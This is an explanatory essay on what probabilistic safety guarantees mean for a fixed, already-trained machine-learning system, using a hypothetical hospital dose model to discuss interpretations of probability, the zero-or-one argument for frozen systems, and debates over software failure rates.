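# What probabilistic safety guarantees mean for a fixed, already-trained system

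## What a probabilistic safety claim has to state

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that a system will avoid a specified harm with at least a stated probability. Engineers have long made such statements about pumps, valves and aircraft parts. Developers and regulators now make them about systems built by machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from data rather than a programmer writing it. It is rarely possible to prove that a large system of this kind never fails. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes worst-case guarantees as difficult to obtain and probabilistic ones as more feasible for complex systems.

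Once training is over, however, the system is a single, fixed object, and people still say that it "is safe with 99% probability". A probability requires something that can turn out in more than one way, and the phrase leaves open what that is.

### The dose model

Suppose a hospital uses a model that recommends a dose of a drug from a patient's record. Its developers trained it on several thousand past records, each paired with the dose a specialist chose. Training adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which dose it recommends for each record, until its recommendations were close to the specialists' choices. The developers then froze the parameters, which gave a fixed system, written θ.

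The input is one patient's record. Each patient has a safe limit, the largest dose they can take without injury, and the harmful event is a recommended dose above that limit. The limit is a fact about the patient's body and may not appear in the record, so the developers cannot simply program the model to stay below it. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) used a metabolic simulator to study a similar case, in which a rule sets how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal and the harm is dangerously low blood sugar.

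Anyone who assigns a probability to harm has to specify a probability space, which has three parts. The first is a set Ω of possible outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. The second is a collection of subsets of Ω, called events, such as "an even number". The third is a function P that gives each event a number under three rules: no probability is negative, Ω as a whole has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov gave these standard axioms in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out. The axioms do not determine which outcomes belong in Ω, and they put almost no constraint on which numbers P should start from.

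A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on the outcome. If Ω is the set of patients who might arrive tomorrow, the patient's record is a random variable, and so is the quantity that equals 1 if the recommended dose is harmful and 0 if it is not. The parameters θ do not vary in this space, because they are the same whoever arrives. If Ω is instead the set of datasets that the developers might have collected, θ is a random variable, because other data would have produced other parameters. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that when researchers check a model's stated uncertainty, the meaning of the result "depends on what is treated as random".

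### Five readings of one phrase

For the dose model there are at least five candidates, and each turns "safe with 99% probability" into a different sentence.

| What varies | The claim about the dose model |
|---|---|
| The inputs | If a patient arrives at random from the population that the hospital treats, the probability is 99% that the model recommends a dose within that patient's safe limit. |
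| The system's own random sampling | If a doctor submits this one patient's record, the model draws random numbers to compute a dose, and the probability is 99% that the dose is within this patient's safe limit. |
| The training data and seeds | If the developers collected new data and trained again from a new random start, the probability is 99% that they would obtain a safe model. |
| The test sample | The hospital tested this model on randomly chosen patients and concluded that it is safe, using a method that wrongly passes an unsafe model for at most 1% of the samples it might draw. |
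| Only the speaker's knowledge | After studying the model and its test results, the hospital's pharmacist is 99% confident that the model is safe. |

In the last three sentences, "safe" describes the model rather than a single dose, so it needs its own definition. The input distribution is the probability distribution of the patients who arrive in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. The failure rate, p(θ), is the probability that θ recommends a harmful dose to a patient from that distribution. The hospital chooses a tolerance, ε, the highest failure rate it will accept, and the safe set S contains every system whose failure rate is at most ε. The requirement that a chosen solution belong to S is a chance constraint. In a robot-control example from Thomas and colleagues, S could contain the neural networks that keep the probability of injuring a person below a threshold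 the user sets. A frozen θ is either in S or outside it, which is why Thomas and colleagues hold that the probability that it is in S can only be zero or one.

Many programs do no sampling internally, but a language model ordinarily picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw. A dose model built on one could recommend 40 milligrams on one run and 60 on the next, with the same parameters and the same patient record. When both the patient and the draw vary, the failure rate averages over both.

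Training involves chance in two places. The developers could have collected different records, and the procedure itself uses random numbers, for instance to set the parameters' starting values and to shuffle the data. A seed is the number that starts such a random sequence. Thomas and colleagues combine the two sources, writing D for the random data together with any random numbers the procedure needs, and a(D) for the resulting system. Haußmann and colleagues separate them because more stable optimisation reduces the spread between runs on the same data, while more data reduces the spread between datasets.

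A guarantee can also average over several things at once. Conformal prediction, for example, surrounds a model's answer with a set of answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. In the dose problem, it could give a range for a patient's safe limit. Haußmann and colleagues explain that the stated 99% is then an average over both the new patient and the patients whose data determined the width of the range. The range may not be right 99% of the time for patients with one particular record.

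This last point is about conditional probability, the probability of one event given another: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) > 0. Suppose the dose model has a failure rate of 1%, 10% of patients have impaired kidneys, and 0.8% of all patients both have impaired kidneys and receive a harmful dose. The probability of harm is then 0.008 / 0.10, or 8%, for patients with impaired kidneys and about 0.2% for everyone else. A claim of 99% safety over all patients would be true but badly misleading to a patient with kidney disease.

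Independence matters when a safety claim covers more than one patient. Two events are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so that learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. "Safe with 99% probability" could mean that each patient independently faces a 1% risk of harm. The probability that a hundred patients all escape harm is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and for a thousand patients it is below one in 20,000. The same phrase could also come from a pharmacist who is 99% confident that the model has no fault, and who thinks that any fault would harm every patient. Her confidence that all patients will escape harm is 99% whether there are a hundred of them or a thousand. The outcomes are not independent for her, because she could conclude from one unharmed patient that the rest will be unharmed too.

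### What kind of fact the number reports

Philosophers disagree about what a probability means even when the claim states what varies. Two of the main interpretations treat probability as a feature of the world, and a third treats it as a feature of someone's opinion.

A frequency interpretation identifies probability with a proportion. In the simplest version, the dose model's failure rate is the number of harmful recommendations divided by the total number of recommendations made for actual patients. After one patient, this rate can only be 0 or 1, which is known as the problem of the single case. Partly to avoid this problem, Richard von Mises and others defined probability as the proportion that would emerge in an endless series of trials. In both versions, the proportion is a property of a group, called the reference class, and everyone belongs to many groups. The next patient's risk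 may be 1% as a patient of this hospital and 8% as a patient with impaired kidneys. Von Mises therefore held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person.

On a propensity interpretation, a probability is a tendency of a physical arrangement to produce certain outcomes, whether or not anyone counts them. Charles Peirce compared a die's tendency to a man's habit. Karl Popper attributed the tendency to the whole set-up for throwing the die, which in the dose example would include the hospital, the district it serves and the way its doctors use the drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Donald Gillies distinguishes tendencies to produce stable frequencies over many repetitions from tendencies to produce a result on one occasion. With the single-occasion kind, a particular patient could have a physical probability of harm, though Gillies objects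 that nobody can test statements about such tendencies.

A credence is a degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti defined it in terms of betting. The pharmacist's credence that the model is safe is 0.99 if she regards 99 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it is safe. Someone whose prices violate the probability axioms would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, and this is the best-known argument that credences ought to obey the axioms. Two pharmacists can both obey the axioms and still disagree widely about the same model.

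David Lewis's Principal Principle connects credence with physical probability. A reasonable person who knows that the chance of an event is x, and knows nothing else that bears on whether it will happen, believes to degree x that it will. A pharmacist who knows that the failure rate is 1% should therefore have credence 0.01 that the next patient's dose will be harmful. But if the tolerance is also 1%, her credence that the model is safe should be 1, because she knows that it meets the tolerance.

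Engineers and machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between aleatory (or aleatoric) and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or a better theory could reduce. Uncertainty about which patient arrives next is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether p(θ) lies below ε is epistemic, because the answer is already fixed and the hospital can learn more about it by testing.

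Where the line falls between chance and missing knowledge depends on how the situation is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats a coin toss as aleatory until someone knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the landing. Likewise, two patients with identical records may have different safe limits because one carries a gene variant that slows the breakdown of the drug. The difference looks like chance to anyone who has only the records, but a genetic test would show that it was something the hospital had not known. Haußmann and colleagues accept that the line can move in most practical cases, but make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where, according to standard theory, there is nothing further to find out.

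Researchers also disagree on how to measure the epistemic part. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, finds one school that measures disagreement among plausible models, another that counts how many models remain plausible, and a third that assesses how well the training data support a prediction. Haußmann and colleagues classify the spread between training runs as epistemic because better methods would shrink it, even though every run makes real random draws. So a developer who reports "epistemic uncertainty of 1%" still has not specified which sentence in the table they mean.

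### The tolerance and the confidence level

Serious guarantees usually contain two numbers: the tolerance, ε, and the confidence level, 1−δ, which is how often a statistical procedure gives a true statement over repeated draws of the data. For the dose model, a complete claim could read: "Using a method that gives a true conclusion for at least 95% of the test samples we might have drawn (1−δ = 0.95), we conclude that the model recommends a harmful dose to at most 1% of the patients who arrive at this hospital (ε = 0.01)." The 1% is a share of patients and the 95% is a share of possible test samples, so multiplying them or quoting only the 95% does not give a meaningful safety claim.

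A confidence level treats the failure rate as fixed and the data as variable, so it is also not the pharmacist's credence. A Bayesian credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of someone's credence after seeing the data. It treats the data as fixed and assigns probabilities to possible values of the unknown failure rate.

Regulators write requirements in the two-number form. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020), a non-binding draft, recommends that injectors used in emergencies such as severe allergic reactions deliver the drug successfully with a reliability of 99.999% "with a 95% level of confidence". The reliability figure allows one failure in 100,000. The FDA chose it because, in its experience, about one failure in 10,000 probably leads to unacceptable rates of injury and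 product recalls, and it feared that requiring fewer than one in a million could cause shortages or delays. The 95% sets how strong the manufacturer's evidence must be.

The probability and the confidence level are easier to confuse when they are equal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* applies a criterion of "95-percent probability at the 95-percent confidence level" that the hottest fuel rod in a reactor core does not undergo a change in boiling that would let it overheat.

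Learning theory has its own version, the "probably approximately correct" or PAC bound. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the data, a model's true error rate is at most the rate observed on those data plus a margin. The margin shrinks with more data and widens with higher required confidence or more candidate models. Haußmann and colleagues, like many others, write ε for this margin, which can lead readers to confuse the uncertainty left by the data with the tolerance the hospital has chosen.

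Both numbers also hold only for a particular input distribution, which the claim has to name. The FDA defines an injector's reliability as the probability that it works as intended over a given time "under specified conditions". If a hospital tests the dose model on adults and then uses it in a new children's ward, the 1% and the 95% don't apply to the new patients. *Science of Safe AI* lists this dependence on the input distribution among the main weaknesses of probabilistic guarantees, along with the danger that sampling will miss rare events.

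## The argument that a fixed system is safe with probability zero or one

A hospital that wants a safe dose model might write its demand straight into the training problem: of all candidate systems, find the best performer that is safe with probability at least 95%. With f(θ) for performance and Θ for the set of candidates, the problem reads:

maximise f(θ) over all θ in Θ, subject to Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ

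Thomas and colleagues consider this formulation and reject it. Each candidate θ either belongs to the safe set S or does not, so Pr(θ ∈ S) is either 1 or 0, and a candidate satisfies the constraint only if it is 1. Lowering the required probability from 99% to 60% makes no difference, because every δ below 1 admits the same systems. The constraint therefore requires θ to be in S, and the user cannot apply it because membership in S depends on a probability distribution that the user does not know.

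Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a linear rule that predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. S contains the rules whose average errors for two groups of applicants differ by at most ε. They invented the applicants, so they can calculate which rules are in S. Average aptitude is 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the résumé score is aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate rule multiplies the score by 2/3, so its average predictions are 2/3 and −2/3. On average, it underrates the first group by 1/3 and overrates the second by 1/3, a gap of about 0.67. If ε is 0.1, the rule is certainly outside S. A user who has only the records of 1,000 past applicants cannot calculate this, but the rule is still outside S.

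The argument is much older than machine learning. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who developed confidence intervals, made it in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He defined the probability of a property as the share of a set of objects, suitably measured, that has the property. If the set has one member, that share must be zero or one. Neyman's example was the average income of London's permanent residents in 1935. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one, and someone would have to find out which. He wrote that anyone who calculated a probability strictly between zero and one had made a mistake or was using a different theory of probability.

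Thomas and colleagues make two different claims about Pr(θ ∈ S). They say that it is "not meaningful" to reason about it, and that it is "necessarily either 0 or 1". If the expression had no meaning, neither would the constraint, so the constraint can be reduced only if Pr(θ ∈ S) has a value. Neyman is more careful. He allows that one can formally treat a constant as a random variable whose probabilities are all zero or one, but calls such probabilities "entirely useless". Anyone who knows that Pr(θ ∈ S) = 1 already knows that p(θ) ≤ ε, which is a simpler statement.

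The argument assumes that θ is not random, that S is not random, and that probability applies only to what is random. Anyone who assigns a probability such as 0.95 to "θ is safe" has to reject one of these assumptions, and the meaning of that probability depends on which one they reject.

### θ before and after training

Before training, the system the developers would obtain, a(D), was a random variable, and Pr(a(D) ∈ S) could have been 0.9. But θ is the value a(D) took on one occasion. Neyman draws the same distinction with the digits of π. If someone picks a digit from the expansion at random, the digit they pick is a random variable. The thousandth decimal is not random, even though it is one of the digits they could pick.

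Lewis argues in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that chances change with time, which implies that θ does not keep the 0.9 as its own chance of being safe. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00, chooses each turn by tossing a coin, and hopes to reach the centre by noon. The chance of success is 42% at the start, falls to 26% by 11:30 after some unlucky turns, and rises to 78% by 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis writes. On this view, the chance that training would yield a safe dose model may have been 90% that morning, but it became 100% or 0% when the developers froze the parameters, even though none of them could tell which.

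Carl Hoefer rejects the conclusion that past events have chance zero or one, because he holds that chances do not change with time. On his view, yesterday's toss of a fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads, and a person who saw it land tails has better information than the chance provides. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, concedes that Lewis's argument will not persuade Hoefer, because it relies on a claim about evidence that Hoefer also rejects, but he defends the conclusion in another way. A forecaster who knows that the chance of sun tomorrow is 50% has no reason to revise that figure on learning that the last ten days were sunny. Eagle's explanation is that the present chance already reflects every relevant cause that has occurred so far. Once an event has occurred, it is among the facts that its chance reflects, so its chance is now 1. He allows exceptions, such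 as a coin that a time traveller tosses in the distant past, but these don't apply to model training.

Even if Hoefer is right, the constraint on θ still has the same problem. The developers could say that their training run had a 90% chance of producing a safe system, but that figure would be the same whichever system came out, even one that had just failed every test, so it couldn't help them choose among candidates.

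The chance may also disappear before training ends. Christopher Meacham's *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* (2005) notes that Lewis also claimed that a deterministic process has no chances strictly between zero and one. Once the developers have their data and random seed, training is ordinarily deterministic, apart from small variations in how the hardware orders its arithmetic. If Lewis is right, the chance is zero or one from that point, even though the developers must still wait for training to finish.

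### A safe set for each population

The second premise, that S is not random, holds only for a given input distribution. Suppose a manufacturer sells the dose model to many hospitals, each of which tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%. The model's failure rate is 0.5% in nine out of ten hospitals and 4% in the rest, which treat many patients with kidney disease. If the manufacturer picks a hospital at random, θ is in that hospital's safe set with probability 0.9, because S varies between hospitals even though the model is the same.

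Thomas and colleagues mention this possibility when they suppose that the distribution of applicants is itself sampled from a "meta-distribution". Neyman similarly noted that an economist could model how London's average income fluctuates from year to year. In that model, average income would be a random variable, and the 1935 figure would be one of its values.

This gives a legitimate probability for a different claim. Across all the manufacturer's hospitals, the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.85%. For the pooled population, θ meets the tolerance and is certainly in S, while one hospital in ten has four times the harm it agreed to accept. Once a particular hospital asks about its own patients, its safe set is fixed and the probability that θ is in it is again zero or one. Someone also has to estimate the 0.9. A manufacturer with hundreds of customers might be able to, but a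 hospital with one population has little data for doing so, and Thomas and colleagues complained that users don't know even the distribution they face.

S can also be uncertain because it may change over time. Next year's patients may differ from this year's if the hospital opens a new ward or a neighbouring hospital closes. If it is still undetermined whether those events will happen, Lewis's account allows a chance strictly between zero and one that θ will be in next year's safe set, even though its parameters won't change.

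### A covered coin and a digit of π

The third premise restricts probability to random things, and many people reject it without noticing. The statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024). He asks for the probability that a coin will come up heads, and people say "50–50". He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it, and asks, "What's your probability it's heads now?" Most people hesitate, then give the same answer. The toss is over and no randomness remains, so they are reporting their own ignorance. Spiegelhalter asks for "your" probability instead of "the" probability because he has seen the coin and his own probability is now zero or one.

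Lewis accepts both chance and credence, and holds that a person's credence in an outcome should be the average of its possible chances, weighted by the person's credence in each. Someone looking at the covered coin has credence 0.5 that the chance of heads is now 1 and credence 0.5 that it is 0, so their credence in heads should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Similarly, a pharmacist can accept that the chance of θ being in S is zero or one and still be 95% confident that the chance is one.

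Neyman knew that his premise was a choice. In Harold Jeffreys's theory, the probability that London's income lay within certain limits, given existing economic knowledge, could be any fraction between zero and one. Neyman thought that several theories of probability could be equally legitimate even if they contradicted each other, just as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry are.

*What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026) explains that de Finetti's slogan denied only that probabilities are properties of the world. He held that they exist as coherent degrees of belief, so he did not accept that there were two kinds of probability to choose between. Costa also objects to Spiegelhalter's suggestion that it is useful to act as if objective probability existed, because this makes probability a convenient fiction, while de Finetti regarded its rules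 as binding on anyone who wants to avoid incoherence. For a follower of de Finetti, "θ is safe with probability 0.95" is an ordinary statement, provided that someone is prepared to hold it as their own degree of belief. Thomas and colleagues consider a constraint on belief, under a separate symbol, and reject it for reasons other than meaninglessness.

The digits of π are a harder problem for people who interpret probability as credence. In 1937, Neyman used the thousandth decimal as an example of something unknown but not random. Nobody had calculated it then, but it is 9 and, unlike the coin, never had a chance of being anything else. It seems reasonable for a person who has not worked it out to have credence 1/2 that it is odd, yet the standard theory forbids this. The axioms give probability 1 to whatever holds in every possible outcome, and the thousandth decimal is the same in all of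 them. In a passage that Ian Hacking takes up in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Leonard Savage points out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the implications of what one already believes, such as whether the 10^100th digit of π is odd. Some philosophers, including Hacking, respond by weakening the standard theory. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), is more cautious about what needs explaining. He points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody directly observes that people have credences below 1 in mathematical truths. Instead, we observe someone saying they are more confident that the 12th digit of π is above 3 than that it is below,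 or making a stupid move at chess.

| Interpretation | The covered coin shows heads | The thousandth decimal of π is odd | θ is in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About half of such tosses show heads. This toss has no probability of its own, or only zero or one. | About half of the known decimals are odd. This decimal has no probability of its own, or only zero or one. | Some share of the systems that the training procedure produces are safe. θ has no probability of its own, or only zero or one. |
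| Chance, as Lewis understands it | It was 1/2 before the toss and is now zero or one. | It was always zero or one. | It may have been in between before training and is now zero or one. |
| Credence | It is 1/2 for someone who has not looked. | It is zero or one in the standard theory, and may be 1/2 in a weaker theory for someone who has not done the calculation. | It can be any value, depending on what the person knows. |

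Whether θ is in S is mostly a question like the one about the coin. The developers know every parameter, so they can calculate the dose for any record, but they can only find out by observation which patients will come and how much of the drug each can tolerate. If they replaced the patients with a simulator whose probabilities they had written down in full, the question would become purely mathematical, as it was for the invented job applicants. Under the standard theory, their credence would then have to be zero or one, although in practice they would probably run the simulator many times and estimate the answer.

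### Can a single case have a probability?

The third premise belongs to a long dispute about whether a single event, as opposed to a series of events, can have a probability. Von Mises denied that one person has a probability of dying, even if we know that person's health in detail. *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability* (2024) replies that he was telling people to ignore the problem instead of solving it. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends a position close to his. It argues that physicists can give a probability for the decay of one atom only because they can measure a whole collection of such atoms, and that saying a particular atom has a probability of decaying is a metaphor.

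Lewis takes the opposite view, that an atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year whether or not any similar atom exists. He also argues that chance and frequency cannot be the same thing. If each of many tosses has the same chance of heads, there is some chance that the proportion of heads will differ from that figure. This would be impossible if the chance were the proportion.

Marcus Appleby goes further in *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* (2004), arguing that "every probability is a single-case probability at the point of empirical application". Someone who avoids single cases might predict only that the proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses will almost certainly be between 0.48 and 0.52. But that run is itself a single event, and saying "almost certainly" assigns a probability to its outcome. A patient who uses a published success rate to choose a treatment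 likewise applies it to one case. This seems right as an account of how people use probabilities. A hospital that installs one dose model cares about the training procedure's success rate only as a guide to that model. This does not show that the rate is a physical property of the model, since a credence would be an equally good guide.

If the hospital does turn the rate into a credence, it has to decide which rate to use. Hans Reichenbach's method was to put the individual into a suitable class and use that class's statistics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a doctor whose patient, Eric, has jaundice. The doctor's degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is the share of jaundice patients who have hepatitis. Henry Kyburg, in *Objective Probability*, uses the smallest class with available statistics that the individual is known to belong to. The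 dose model belongs both to the class of systems its training procedure produces and to the class of medical models its developer has released. The share of safe systems may be 90% in the first class and 70% in the second. If neither class contains the other, Kyburg's rule does not determine which one to use.

Alan Hájek, whose argument *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports, thinks that essentially every interpretation of probability has some version of this difficulty. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is really a problem, because people can choose a method of prediction that is calibrated on the cases that matter to them, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. That is good advice for a regulator who reviews hundreds of models, but a hospital that will install only one has no obvious set of cases to insist on.

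### The probability inside the definition of S

This argument does not affect the claim that θ harms 0.1% of patients, because the patient varies even though θ is fixed. The failure rate, Pr(harm given θ), can therefore take any value from zero to one. Thomas and colleagues distinguish this rate, the probability that a solution will cause harm, from the probability that a training procedure will return a solution with a high probability of causing harm. The statement θ ∈ S means only that the failure rate is within the tolerance.

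Suppose that p(θ) is 0.1%. If a hospital's tolerance is 1%, then Pr(θ ∈ S) = 1. If the hospital lowers its tolerance to 0.05%, then Pr(θ ∈ S) = 0 and the model is "safe with probability zero", even though it still gives 999 patients in 1,000 a dose within their limit. A model that is "safe with probability one" can still harm patients. At a tolerance of 1%, the phrase describes a model that harms one patient in 1,000 as well as a model that harms nine.

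Thomas and colleagues call the probability of harm a property "inherent to a solution" and unrelated to the available data. Collecting more test results does not change a finished model's failure rate, but that rate also depends on the patient population. The same θ had failure rates of 0.5% and 4% in the manufacturer's different hospitals.

The zero-or-one argument can also apply to a single patient. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that a person, Alice, will either die within the next year or not, and that nobody will ever observe more than one outcome for her. Suppose that Alice is the dose model's next patient and that the model does no random sampling. Her record determines the dose, and her body determines the limit. If both are already settled, the dose is either above the limit or not, so the probability of harm to Alice is zero or one, by the same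 reasoning that applied to θ. The 0.1% figure applies to a patient drawn at random, so the hospital needs a reason to treat its actual patients as random draws.

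## Randomness over inputs: how deterministic software can have a failure rate

The plain dose model does no random sampling, so it recommends the same dose every time it receives the same record. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether a program like this can have a failure rate. Their argument shows when a hospital may treat its patients as random draws.

### Systematic faults and random failures

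Reliability engineers traditionally distinguish random failures from systematic ones. When a valve sticks because its spring has corroded, the failure is random, since identical valves in identical service would stick at different times. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, and software is the usual example. Programs do not corrode, and one that gives a wrong answer for an input will do so whenever that input recurs, until someone corrects the fault. Some engineers concluded from this that probability has no place in assessing software.

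Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls this distinction "very misleading". "Systematic" describes how a fault becomes a failure, which is deterministic. But people who rely on a program care about when it will fail, and that depends on when a triggering input arrives, which nobody knows in advance.

For the dose model, let F be the set of patients to whom θ would give a harmful dose. Each patient is either in F or outside it. If X is the next patient, drawn from the input distribution, then

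p(θ) = Pr(X ∈ F)

and all the randomness is in X. The model determines who belongs to F, and the world determines how often such people arrive.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, pictures this as an urn of balls. Each ball represents one past run of a program and is labelled with that run's input. It is white if the output was correct and black if not. Common inputs appear on more balls than rare ones. Someone who draws a ball, puts it back and stirs the urn has a definite probability of drawing black each time, although no ball ever changes colour. If the balls represent 10,000 of the dose model's past patients and 10 are black, that probability is 0.1%. The standard statistics apply to any input distribution, provided that it stays the same. Ladkin was partly correcting a reliability expert who believed that they apply only when all inputs are equally likely.

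A program can therefore contain many faults and still rarely fail. Littlewood reproduces figures from a 1984 study of problem reports on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Nick Tudor, a safety consultant, disagreed in a mailing-list exchange with Littlewood. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, grants that the environment is almost certainly random, but says that the software is not and so has no "reliability". In his view, it either works in its context of use or it doesn't.

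Much of this disagreement is about whether a failure rate belongs to the code alone or to the code in a particular environment. Littlewood had written that "the reliability of a software product" is a loose way of referring to the product in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Tudor is right that code has no failure rate on its own, but it does have one when paired with an input distribution, and p(θ) never meant more than that. Tudor's all-or-nothing property is also real, but it is a different property, which is whether the program contains any fault that its users could trigger. A dose model trained on a few thousand records almost certainly contains such a fault, so knowing this would not help a hospital decide whether to use the model.

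### The Bernoulli model and its critics

A failure rate describes one use of a system. To draw conclusions about many uses, engineers often add the Bernoulli model, which treats each use as a trial that ends in success or failure. The model assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the probability of failure, p, is the same every time. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Testers use this formula to infer a low failure rate from a long run without failures. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a table based on it, while the aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its committee did not trust the available methods.

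Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, call the use of this model for software "fundamentally flawed". They mainly object to the assumption that p is constant. Suppose a program adds one to a counter whenever it runs, and the counter can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times, and a tester who stopped there would have seen no failures. On the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong.

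In another example from Daniels and Tudor, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They argue that software depends on its environment in ways that are very hard to list, and that the environment keeps changing.

Two replies followed within months. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the two assumptions do not always hold, but object to rejecting the model when they do hold. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the examples violate the conditions for using the model, so they cannot count against it.

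Ladkin says of the counter that Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial, which needs a specified starting state as well as an input and an outcome. He describes a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and then clears all its memory before it is activated again. Every trial begins from the same state, so earlier trials cannot affect later ones. A device that kept its counter would have dependent trials, so the model should not be applied to it. Littlewood and Strigini add that in their 1997 guidance for the European Space Agency, they had explained how to handle software with memory.

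The counter also shows that a system can have a failure rate without fitting the Bernoulli model. In the long run, the program fails once in every 65,536 runs, but the runs are not independent. Independent trials at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 65,536 consecutive runs, whereas the counter makes a failure certain.

Ladkin's answer works only if the system also restarts in use. If a laboratory clears the memory before each test but the product will run for months without a restart, the tests don't represent the product in use. Daniels and Tudor similarly deny that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin replies that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are very nearly the same Bernoulli process. That is true when each trial starts afresh. For software that accumulates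 state, Daniels and Tudor are right, because a million copies that each ran once would never reveal the counter's fault.

The dose model is less exposed to this problem because its parameters never change and it can treat each record separately. But the software around it may not keep records separate. For example, a program that stores a doctor's earlier queries could let one patient's details affect another's dose.

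Discussing leap years, Littlewood and Strigini say that a tester must sample all the dates on which the program will be used, and call failing to do so "a textbook mistake". Ladkin points out that if a program fails on a particular date, the date is one of its inputs. The test record contains only past dates, so it supports no useful conclusion about future ones.

This defence of the statistics is sound, but it requires the tester to know that the date matters. Ladkin accepts that unrecognised inputs are a practical problem. He describes an experiment in the North Sea in which a ship's radar stopped working when the ship sailed through an area where GPS was jammed. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to depend on GPS timing. Ladkin advises developers to understand exactly what their system takes as input and to avoid library code they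 haven't analysed.

That remedy is much harder to apply to a trained model. Its developers can list the fields in a patient's record, but they did not choose which patterns in those fields affect the dose. The model may depend on the format in which one laboratory reports kidney function, and a software update at that laboratory could then make the model fail, as 29 February made the program fail. Of the objections in the dispute, this one matters most for machine learning.

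A program can have a constant failure probability p even if it contains many faults, each with its own probability of being triggered. If three faults in the dose model affect 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% of patients, with no overlap, each randomly drawn patient has a 1% probability of triggering one of them. The differences between the faults matter only if the mix of patients changes. Jones, in *Two Preprints*, supports Daniels and Tudor with a different argument, that these differences limit a model made for coin tosses to very simple systems. The example shows that this is wrong. Daniels and Tudor also observe that defects cluster in a few components, which is useful for finding faults but does not affect whether p is constant.

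The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini defend it for reactor protection systems, which may go a year between demands. They report that statistical testing eventually showed, with high confidence, that the software protecting Sizewell B, a British reactor, met its requirement of no more than one failure per thousand demands. Both sides also agree that testing before an aircraft enters service cannot establish the one-in-a-billion failure rates that aviation requires.

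They disagree about what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor favour mathematical proof that software meets its specification, backed by testing. Littlewood and Strigini fear that engineers will abandon measurement and simply assure the public that they followed good practice. Proof is of limited use for the dose model because nobody can write down each patient's safe limit as a specification.

### A failure rate for which patients?

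Suppose the dose model harms 1% of the hospital's patients. Children make up 5% of the patients, and the model harms 6% of them, so the rate for adults is about 0.7%. For one child, Maria, the rate is zero or one, as it was for Alice. All of these rates are correct for the same model in the same hospital.

This is the reference class problem again. In 2007 Alan Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. Maria would then have no single probability of harm, only a probability given that she is a patient, or given that she is a child. This removes the apparent contradiction between 1% and 6%, but Hájek conceded that it does not settle which figure to act on.

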